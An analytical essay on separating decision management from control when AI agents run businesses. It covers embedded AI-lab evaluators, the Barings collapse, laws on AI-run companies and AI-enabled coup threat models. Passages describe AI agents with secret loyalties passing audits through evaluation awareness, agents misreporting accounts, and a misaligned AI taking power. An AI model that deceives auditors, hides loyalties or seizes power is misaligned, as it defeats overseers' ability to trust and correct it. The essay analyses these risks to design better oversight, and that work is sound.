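Some evaluators have more independent interests than others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Even with self-funded evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, much as managers often nominate the outside directors who are supposed to control them.

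Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell evaluators less, so even an evaluator who can read the same documents as employees may miss what they know but have not written down.

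There are few evaluators for the amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, put METR's team at Anthropic at six people and doubted that they could do more than sample the company's work. His firm sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but his point about sampling holds. Six people can investigate a few incidents or safety claims thoroughly, but they cannot read everything that Anthropic's agents do. They need some say over which part they read, or the company can steer them towards the records with the fewest problems.

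Even a thorough evaluation only measures performance, without applying consequences. A board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it, but an embedded evaluator has no such power over a company that continues to train a dangerous model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on development decisions. The company could give them more influence by committing in advance to pause a project when an evaluator reports a specified problem. Without such a commitment, any penalty has to come from customers, investors or governments, who can act only on what the evaluator is free to publish.

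## One operator holding every role

Outside evaluation matters most when nobody inside an organisation can refuse the operator. The operator may be an employee spending the shareholders' money, an owner spending her own, or an AI system acting as buyer, approver and auditor under different job titles. The records can look equally tidy in all three cases, but the cases differ in who bears the losses and who else could have prevented them.

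### An employee with other people's money

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, lost £827 million through unauthorised trades. Leeson was the head trader and also ran the back office, which confirms, records and settles trades. The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), appeared that July. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, summarised its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

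A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Barings had authorised Leeson to buy futures on one exchange and sell the same amount on another when the prices on the two exchanges briefly differed. This carried little risk, because a gain on one exchange would offset a loss on the other. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hid the bets in an account numbered 88888.

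Leeson's control of the back office let him make the authorised business look profitable. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, describes how he did this. On 20 January 1995, the hidden account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts from one of the authorised accounts at 18,950 points each, but the books recorded an average price of 19,019. At ¥500 a point, the extra 69 points moved about ¥240 million from the hidden account to the authorised one. Five such trades within a week moved a net ¥2.2 billion. Leeson had also asked a systems consultant to remove account 88888 from the daily reports to London.

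| Step | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Leeson proposes trades within his mandate | He placed unmatched bets and sold options, which his mandate did not allow |
| Ratification | London approves any new kind of trade, and any money for it, after checking the reasons | Nobody approved the bets, and London sent the money without an independent check |
| Implementation | A separate back office confirms each trade and records its true price | Leeson's own staff settled the trades and changed prices on his instructions |
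| Monitoring | Someone independent reconciles the trades, the money and the profits, and managers act on any discrepancy | Staff and auditors noticed discrepancies, but managers left Leeson in charge |

The requests for money gave the London office a good chance to stop him. Exchanges require traders to deposit margin, which is money to cover possible losses. From November 1994, the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum, half for clients' trades and half for the bank's own. Clients and the bank were unlikely to need identical amounts day after day, and several people in London noticed. In February a settlements clerk found that his counterpart in Singapore had been making up the breakdown to fit the total, but Barings kept paying. Its managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, but did not ask why they held only about £31 million in collateral from those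 clients.

In August 1994, internal auditors called Leeson's position "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop immediately, but Leeson never gave up any of these duties. The Independent reports that when the group treasurer later wanted a reconciliation of the client loans, the task went to Jones and Leeson. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange wrote to ask about a $116 million margin shortfall in account 88888, and Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

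Acting on the audit would probably have saved the bank. At the end of 1994, Leeson's cumulative losses were a little over £200 million and Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that the bank might have survived if it had discovered the losses then. According to The Independent, inspectors in Singapore thought that, until February 1995, timely action could probably have prevented the collapse.

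The inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives, but his pay rewarded the profits he reported. His managers believed he had made $46 million in 1994 and proposed a $720,000 bonus. He had actually lost $296 million, nearly all of it other people's money.

The Singapore business later sued its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche, for failing to uncover the fraud. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, the court found that heads of small brokers in Singapore usually ran both offices and that the practice added minimal risk. The court was considering what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the inquiry's view. The court also found that the managing director of the Singapore business would have prevented or detected the fraud if he had done his job, and it reduced the damages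 by up to 80% for the company's own failings. Combining the two offices may therefore be fairly safe as long as somebody else checks the money and the trades. At Barings, the people who could have checked them relied on Leeson's explanations.

Companies still ignore warnings from their own audit and compliance teams. The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, linked 54% of the 97 fines that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority issued from 2021 to 2025 directly to failures of internal control. In several of the cases it examined, those teams had raised the problem years earlier.

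### An owner with her own money

An owner gains nothing by hiding a loss from herself. Fama and Jensen argued that it can be efficient for her to handle both decision management and decision control if she has the knowledge her decisions require and bears their results. AI agents let such an owner run much more of a business without hiring anyone.

Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents* retells the story of Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer who spoke to The New York Times. Bell uses OpenClaw, a platform on which the user sets goals and AI agents divide up the work. His agents first handled client intake, answered routine enquiries and organised financial documents. Later they judged which emails were urgent, prepared preliminary case summaries and sometimes questioned clients directly. They could finish hours of administrative work in minutes, faster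 than Bell could follow.

Bell thought the benefits had so far outweighed the risks. This is one user's impression, and the article gives no figures for the agents' mistakes or the clients' results. Alexey Grigorev's account of how his coding agent deleted a database is more informative about what can go wrong, because he traced the sequence of errors himself.

The sisters in the bed workshop know everything that bears on their decisions. A lawyer whose agents read his emails and choose which ones he sees may bear the loss from a bad decision without knowing that anyone made it. He is then more like an investor who leaves a company's management to others, and has the same reason to ratify and monitor the important decisions. For example, he could read every message that mentions a court date and a random sample of those the agents marked as routine.

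The lawyer also does not bear the whole loss. If an agent misses a deadline, he may lose a fee and some of his reputation, while the client may lose a house. The client can sue, but a successful claim recovers only what the lawyer or his insurer can pay.

Limited liability weakens the owner's incentive further, because the owner of a limited company can generally lose no more than she has put into it. Suppose she has invested £50,000 and her agents find a contract that is equally likely to gain £200,000 or lose £300,000. On average the contract loses £50,000. But if p is the probability of success, her own average result is:

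p × gain − (1 − p) × the smaller of the loss and her stake = 0.5 × £200,000 − 0.5 × £50,000 = £75,000

She should accept the contract if she cares only about her own money, since suppliers, customers and lenders would bear the other £250,000 of any loss. They would lose £125,000 on average. If she had unlimited liability and enough savings to pay, she would refuse.

Fama and Jensen thought one person holding every role mattered less in small organisations, which have little risk to share and don't usually need much of the owner's wealth to guarantee their promises. In 1983 a business with one worker could make only a limited number of promises. With AI agents, one person might take orders from 10,000 customers. Such a business is small by headcount but may owe its customers far more than its owner could repay.

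The owner's incentive also weakens when she sells shares, because she then bears only part of the cost of her waste. Fama and Jensen predicted that a small entrepreneurial business will introduce ways to separate management from control when it takes venture capital from outsiders. An investor might insist on monthly accounts, a seat on the board and a veto over large contracts. One-person businesses that run on AI agents offer a new test of this prediction. If founders who kept every role routinely raised money from outsiders at a price that did not reflect the extra risk, that would be evidence against the theory.

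### Controls for a business with no second employee

The owner of a business with one worker can bring in a second party from outside through a bank limit, a second signatory or an accountant. Which of these she needs depends on whom it is meant to protect.

A bank limit protects the owner from her agents. If the bank refuses any payment above £2,000 and only she can change the limit, a faulty agent can't empty the account in one payment. She also needs a daily limit, so that the agent can't split a large payment into small ones. Neither limit protects her customers from her if she can raise it on her phone in a minute. To protect them, the bank would have to get another person's consent before raising a limit, or at least notify that person and wait two days.

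Unlike a fixed limit, a second signatory can judge whether a payment makes sense. The owner might ask her accountant or a retired colleague to approve payments above £5,000. The signatory has to receive the invoice directly and be free to refuse. A husband who approves whatever his wife forwards provides no control. If the owner makes few large payments, approving them takes perhaps an hour of the signatory's time each month, although an urgent payment may have to wait while the signatory is on holiday.

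An outside accountant can find what a limit lets through, such as a duplicate invoice for £300. But an operator can easily prepare for the accountant's visit, as Nick Leeson did at Barings. In most months from February 1993, he made false entries to bring account 88888 to zero at month end and reversed them the next day. The court held that the auditors could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance had no open trades. It found them negligent on other points, including accepting a payment that arrived on 1 October 1992 but appeared in the books as received on 30 September.

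This trick becomes much less useful if the accountant chooses the date at random. An operator who clears an account for one day each month does so on only 12 days of the year, so a random date has a 97% chance of missing those days. The accountant still has to know that the account exists, so she should get a list of accounts from the bank and ask some customers directly what they owe, instead of relying on the operator's records.

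An owner may sensibly decide that such checks cost too much. Suppose a faulty agent would overpay suppliers by £500 a month from January until the annual accounts revealed it in December. A monthly check costing £1,800 a year would stop this after one month and save £5,500, so it is worth the fee to the owner only if the chance of such a fault in a given year is at least about one in three. If the check would also prevent £12,500 of losses to her clients, it would be worth the fee to the owner and clients together at a chance of one in ten. An owner who counts only her own losses will therefore buy too little checking, which gives clients, insurers or professional bodies a reason to require it.

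Monthly checks can also be too slow. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that a quarter of Barings' eventual gross losses came on a single day. A business whose agents can commit large sums quickly therefore needs limits that apply before each transaction, with the accountant's checks as a supplement.

### One AI system with several job titles

An AI system can also hold every role without one person instructing each agent. A lead agent might write the instructions for a purchasing agent, an approving agent and an auditing agent, or copies of one model might fill all three roles. We have to decide which differences between the agents would make them separate decision-makers.

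| Difference between proposer and approver | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some shared mistakes | One operator instructing both |
| Instructions | Both pursuing the same narrow target | Their author rewriting both |
| Information | The approver relying on facts the proposer misread or invented | Both misjudging facts they read correctly |
| Who can change them | One party arranging both the proposal and its approval | Honest mistakes that both make |

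The last row determines whether the organisation has separated management from control, because Fama and Jensen's test is about who holds the rights over a decision. The other rows affect how useful the second judgement is. In Project Vend, Anthropic's staff could change both the AI chief executive and the shopkeeper, so they were the final controllers regardless of the agents' titles.

A company can check this by listing everyone who could, without anyone else's agreement, change how each agent decides. The list should include those who can edit its instructions, replace its model, choose what it reads or reset its permissions. Suppose the bed company's lists are:

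purchasing agent: {operations manager, system administrator, model developer}

approving agent: {finance manager, system administrator, model developer}

The managers differ, but the system administrator and the model developer appear on both lists. Either could arrange both a purchase and its approval, so the roles are not fully separate. The company can remove the administrator from both lists by requiring two administrators to agree to any change. It can limit each developer to one list by buying the approving agent from a different developer. A cheaper option is to run a fixed version of the model on the company's own computers, which prevents the developer from changing it later but does not protect against faults or hidden instructions already in it.

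A lead agent that can rewrite both agents' instructions also belongs on both lists. As with a human operator, the remedy is for someone else to control the approver's instructions.

The lists can include only what the company knows about its own systems, so they may omit a contractor with an old password. They also leave out influence that falls short of control, such as a purchasing agent's ability to argue with the approver until it gives in. Even so, a company can more easily find out who can edit a file than decide whether two AI systems are one individual.

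### When the operator no longer needs staff

A leader of a large organisation who wants to do something illegal needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell someone. This is an informal check that does not appear in any list of permissions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove it. Their main concern was the seizure of political power. A head of government who could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need much human support for a coup. They also warned that the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a small group.

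Davidson's interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI. This is the right comparison, because the argument depends on how much protection human cooperation gives us now. Suppose that a scheme needs n people and each of them independently refuses with probability q. If one refusal is enough to stop it:

probability that the scheme goes ahead = (1 − q)ⁿ

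If the scheme needs 20 people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, it goes ahead about 12% of the time. If AI agents that always comply replace 18 of them, this rises to 81%. Agents that sometimes refuse may not help much. If copies of one model fill all 20 posts and either all refuse or all comply, a 10% chance of refusal still leaves a 90% chance that the scheme goes ahead.

An operator can also rehearse requests to AI agents. A general who asks a colonel to join a coup immediately risks exposure. Someone with a private copy of a model could try hundreds of versions of the same request until one worked, and nobody else would know unless an outsider received the logs.

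Barings is a reason to doubt that human cooperation protects us as well as the formula suggests. Leeson's settlements staff altered prices when he told them to, a consultant removed the secret account from the reports, and staff in London joked about the state of the Singapore office while the bank kept sending it money. Many people took part, but most saw only a small piece of what was happening and had no clear reason to refuse. The value of q is low when people do not understand what they are helping with, and should be higher when the wrongdoing is obvious, as when an officer orders soldiers to arrest members of parliament. Even then the check often fails, since every successful military coup has relied on soldiers who obeyed.

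Human staff can also use their power to block legitimate decisions. A finance department that refuses to cooperate with a new chief executive may be protecting the shareholders or only its own budget. This is a fair objection to treating every loss of staff resistance as a loss of control, but it does not justify the operator removing staff who would refuse to help with fraud.

A reader's reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong argues that anyone who tries to seize power with AI has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. A cautious plotter might therefore hold back, but the reader concluded that one who goes ahead makes it easier for a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) to take power for itself. On a smaller scale, a company operator who dismisses her accountants so that nobody can question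 her also loses the people who could have told her that her agents were misreporting the accounts.

A company without staff still depends on outsiders. Its bank can block a payment, its suppliers can refuse an order and a court can freeze its assets. The argument is therefore weaker for an ordinary business than for a government that controls the army and the police. These outside checks on a business would weaken if banks and suppliers left their decisions to AI agents that approve any request with valid credentials.

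Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed that AI developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most capable models with several institutions. They wanted governments to oversee the leading AI projects, adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers has the clearest effect, because no single developer can then change every agent, but it costs more and makes the systems harder to connect. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse the same capabilities.

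AI agents that reliably followed a rule to refuse illegal orders could be a stronger check than human conscience. An agent that refused 99% of the time would protect every post it filled. But whoever can retrain the agent or replace it with a more obedient one can remove this protection everywhere at once, so the operator must not be able to do either alone. An agent with a secret loyalty could also pass an audit by recognising that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness that Apollo Research warned about.

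A company can also keep people in the few posts where a refusal would stop the whole process, such as releasing large payments and approving changes to the agents' instructions. It doesn't need many people if they understand what they are approving. Three people who each refuse a fraudulent request half the time would let it through 12.5% of the time, about as often as 20 people who each refuse a tenth of the time. Three people are easier to bribe or dismiss than 20, so the board, not the operator, should appoint them and decide whether they keep their jobs.

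## What the law requires of those who ratify and monitor

A board can protect employees who refuse a fraudulent payment only if the operator does not also control the board. Company law does little to ensure this. Delaware was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Delaware law requires directors to be human beings, but a board may have only one director, who may also run the company.

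### What a board may delegate

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, *Board of directors*, requires a corporation's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The phrase "under the direction of" allows wide delegation. If the bed company were a Delaware corporation, its directors could let one AI agent order castors and another approve the orders, without looking at any of the orders.

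The board cannot delegate everything. A committee that exercises the board's powers must consist of directors, so an AI agent cannot sit on one. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, which makes the shareholders a second ratifier. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) introduces these duties much as Fama and Jensen would have, by pointing out that the shareholders' investment is at risk but the directors manage the business.

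Directors must also monitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Delaware judgments *Caremark* (1996) and *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) among the authorities for a duty to maintain systems that report material risks to the board. In *Marchand*, which followed a fatal listeria outbreak at an ice-cream maker, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for learning about food safety. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so directors who set up a reasonable system are usually not liable if it fails. The bed company's directors do not have to read castor orders, but they should have some way of learning that the purchasing agent has paid forged invoices.

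Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees, committees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent's log may count as a company record. The agent's opinion that an order is sound is harder to fit in, because the experts the section describes are persons. Directors would be safer relying on an officer who had checked the agent's work.

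### One human director is enough

The law gives ratification and monitoring to a human being, but the same person may also initiate and implement decisions. Section 141 allows a board of one, and Section 142 lets one person hold any number of offices. The bed company's sole director could therefore also be its chief executive, its treasurer and the operator of all its AI agents.

Delaware comes closest to requiring a separate ratifier when a director has a personal interest in a deal. Suppose a director of the bed company owns a castor factory and wants the company to buy from it. Under section 144, nobody can overturn the deal because of her interest if directors without such an interest approve it knowing the material facts, if shareholders without one approve it, or if it is fair to the company. When most of the board has an interest, the directors' approval must come through a committee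 of at least two who do not. Directors who have no stake in the deal may still make the same mistakes as she does. A sole director has no colleagues to approve the deal, so she must persuade the other shareholders or show that the deal was fair.

The Delaware Code's *Management by stockholders* (2020) section lets a close corporation, which has few shareholders and no public market for its shares, do without a board. The shareholders then manage the business and take on the liabilities of directors. The sisters in the bed workshop could use this form. It would fit Fama and Jensen's argument, since the people who both manage and control decisions would also bear the risk.

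The UK's *Companies Act 2006* is looser about who may be a director. Section 155 requires at least one natural person, and the official note on the section confirms that the others may be companies or other legal persons, but an AI system is neither a natural nor a legal person. A public company needs two directors and a private company only one, but neither rule requires one director to check another. Parliament has also passed a rule requiring every director to be human, with exceptions that ministers may allow, but by August 2026 it was in force only for specified purposes.

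The law professor Stephen Bainbridge opposed such rules in a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), because they prevent companies from trying out specialist firms as their boards. His argument does not easily apply to AI agents, because shareholders could sue a specialist firm and its employees would have careers to lose.

British law also treats "shadow directors", people whose instructions a company's directors usually follow, as officers for some offences. An operator who tells a nominal director what to sign may therefore be liable even though her own name is not on the register.

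### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued from 2014 onwards that American law might already allow a company with nobody in it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules by contract. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and then withdraws without naming a successor. The LLC is still a legal person that owns its bank account and can sign contracts, and the software, which is not a legal person, decides what it does.

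A model law that many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule. Critics doubt that judges would read a rule about winding up companies as permission to run one without members, and the answer depends on statutes whose drafters did not have such a company in mind. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company alone.

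If Bayern's device worked, the company would combine all four steps in one AI system and have no residual claimants. Fama and Jensen expected a charity, which also lacks residual claimants, to need a board of donors. Bayern's company would have no donors either, so only its creditors and customers would have a reason to monitor it, and they would have no right to dismiss the software.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

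John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, want the state to test a new form of company managed by an AI agent. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, within a state-run 30-month trial. Fasken expects the legislature to return to the bill in January 2027.

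| Step | Delaware corporation | Proposed AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Anyone the board allows to propose | AI agent |
| Ratification | Human board, or whoever it delegates to | AI agent, with no duty to ask the owner |
| Implementation | Officers, employees or software | AI agent |
| Monitoring | Board; shareholders can remove directors | Owner, who can replace the agent or close the company; state officials |

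The draft blocks Bayern's device by requiring an AIC to have exactly one member, dissolving it if it has none, and barring it from being the member of another AIC. The agent must record every action it takes, and the member can read all the records. She can also change the agent's training and abilities, so she can be the final controller if she chooses. But no provision requires her to approve anything in advance, and none specifically requires her to read the records, although she owes the company a general duty of care.

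Her reason to open it depends on how much she can lose. In the last section, an owner with £50,000 at stake accepted a contract that was equally likely to gain £200,000 or lose £300,000. With a larger stake, up to the full loss, her average result is:

0.5 × £200,000 − 0.5 × stake

This becomes negative once her stake exceeds £200,000. A capital requirement can therefore make her refuse bad gambles, but only if it grows with the gambles the agent can take. The draft leaves the minimum amount to the Secretary of State and adds that the company must have "sufficient capital" for its business, a phrase that a court would probably have to interpret after something had gone wrong.

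It is also unclear who would pay the remaining £250,000 if the contract failed. Under one provision, the member is not personally liable for the company's debts. Another requires her to add enough capital to keep the company adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, the second provision could make her cover the whole loss, which would defeat the first. The legislature would need to resolve this, because the member's reason to monitor depends on whether she would bear the loss.

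Most critics assume that the protection would hold. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an* quotes the law professor Andrew Baker, who expected "an overly generous liability shield". James Comer, chair of the House of Representatives' oversight committee, raised the same worry in an October letter to Delaware's governor. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Frank Burns, a state representative, thought the protection would encourage the use of riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez, quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, replied that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The draft supports her in part, since members lose the protection if they use the company for fraud, or if they let it act outside its stated purpose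 when they should have known.

Fasken relays an objection, also raised by Kolt, that penalties which deter human managers do not deter an AI manager. Better drafting would not fix this. The firm also asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the log. Fasken describes coding limits into each agent and checking every action against them beforehand, but the draft of 2 June contains neither measure. Both would strengthen control over implementation, provided they were kept outside the agent.

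State officials would provide most of the separation between decision management and decision control. A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit, and the Secretary of State could suspend companies and inspect their records. She would also recommend applications to the committee, chair it and appoint two of its members. Approval takes six votes, and she and her appointees would have three, so she could not ratify her own recommendations alone. However, the draft rules out judicial review of the committee's decisions under the state's administrative procedures law and keeps the companies' records confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to check how well the committee was doing its job.

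The trial may be narrower than its critics fear. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, excluding individuals. On this wording, an AIC could sell goods to a hospital but not to a patient.

Argentina's government has proposed a similar form. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14 of its bill, under which an "automated company" needs no staff for its ordinary operations and is liable with its own assets for damage that its AI agents cause. Reports differ on who would control the company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who say the text sent to the Senate allowed AI agents to fill the board. The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* reports that the bill requires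 a human administrator to supervise the AI's decisions.

Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the Senate's committees resumed debate in August despite criticism of the bill. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the party would seek to require each automated company to have humans responsible for it. This would give injured customers someone to pursue, but it would not separate decision management from decision control, because a responsible human could also be the operator.

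### Two people for one identification

The European Union's AI Act applies to particular uses of AI, whatever form of company uses it. Article 14 requires the developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting its output too readily, override that output and stop the system. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

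This gives a person the power to refuse an output, but she does not have to approve each one. The overseer may be the same manager who asked for the output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding whom to dismiss, but not ordering castors. If Andon Market had been in Europe, its AI manager's recommendation to dismiss an employee who was late would probably have fallen under these rules once they applied.

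Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The AI system initiates the decision and each of these people must ratify it, so any one of them can stop the process.

If the two people checking a match each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, both will confirm 1% of them when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not copy the first, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake. The Act does not require them to answer to different managers. EU or national lawmakers may waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks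 disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that no human ratifies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, which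 works as an appeal. An AI agent that approves another agent's refusal of a loan does not satisfy the article, since the whole process remains automated.

Adding a human at the end may not be enough either. In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower might get no explanation, because the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen and SCHUFA would not have to.

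In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority. The bank had the right to ratify, but SCHUFA's score largely determined the outcome. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

That finding is suggestive but not conclusive, for the same reason that a high approval rate does not show carelessness. A careful loan officer who studies an applicant's debts may independently reach a decision that matches the score. A bank could test this by giving its officers fictitious applications that are identical except for a randomly chosen score. If they refuse 95% of the applications with low scores and 5% of those with high scores, the officers are mostly following the score. If the figures are 55% and 45%, they are mostly using the rest of the file.

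*SCHUFA* makes it risky to have a person merely approve a system's output, but Article 22 still requires only that a human with real influence make the decision, and that person may work for the manager who chose the scoring system. The article also protects the people a decision affects, so the bed company's shareholders could not use it to challenge the price of castors.

### Audits of AI developers

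Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. It gives the measuring part of monitoring to an outsider, so a human inside the company would not be enough. The auditor does not ratify anything, and someone else has to impose penalties. If a failure is equally likely on any day of the year, the next audit comes six months later on average, so annual audits cannot replace the closer access that embedded evaluators are meant to have.

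The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The internal controls could apply to any of the four steps. The auditor measures and the committee can act on the findings, so together they could carry out both parts of monitoring. But the committee is separate from management only to the extent that its members are, and section 141 of Delaware's corporation law allows a committee of one director, who may be the chief executive. The accord is also voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring its auditor.

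A public promise may still have legal consequences. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. If courts accept the claim that OpenAI misled the public, a company that advertises controls it does not apply could be liable even though the law did not require those controls.

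The Illinois audits may not last until 2028. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would override state AI laws for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies develop models, which would probably rule out audits of developers. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the draft, said in November that Congress could pass it by the end of the year. On the same day, a bipartisan group of governors called for independent audits of the most advanced models and asked Congress to preserve state protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that many of them have promised to investigate AI companies, but that it is unclear what form new legislation will take.
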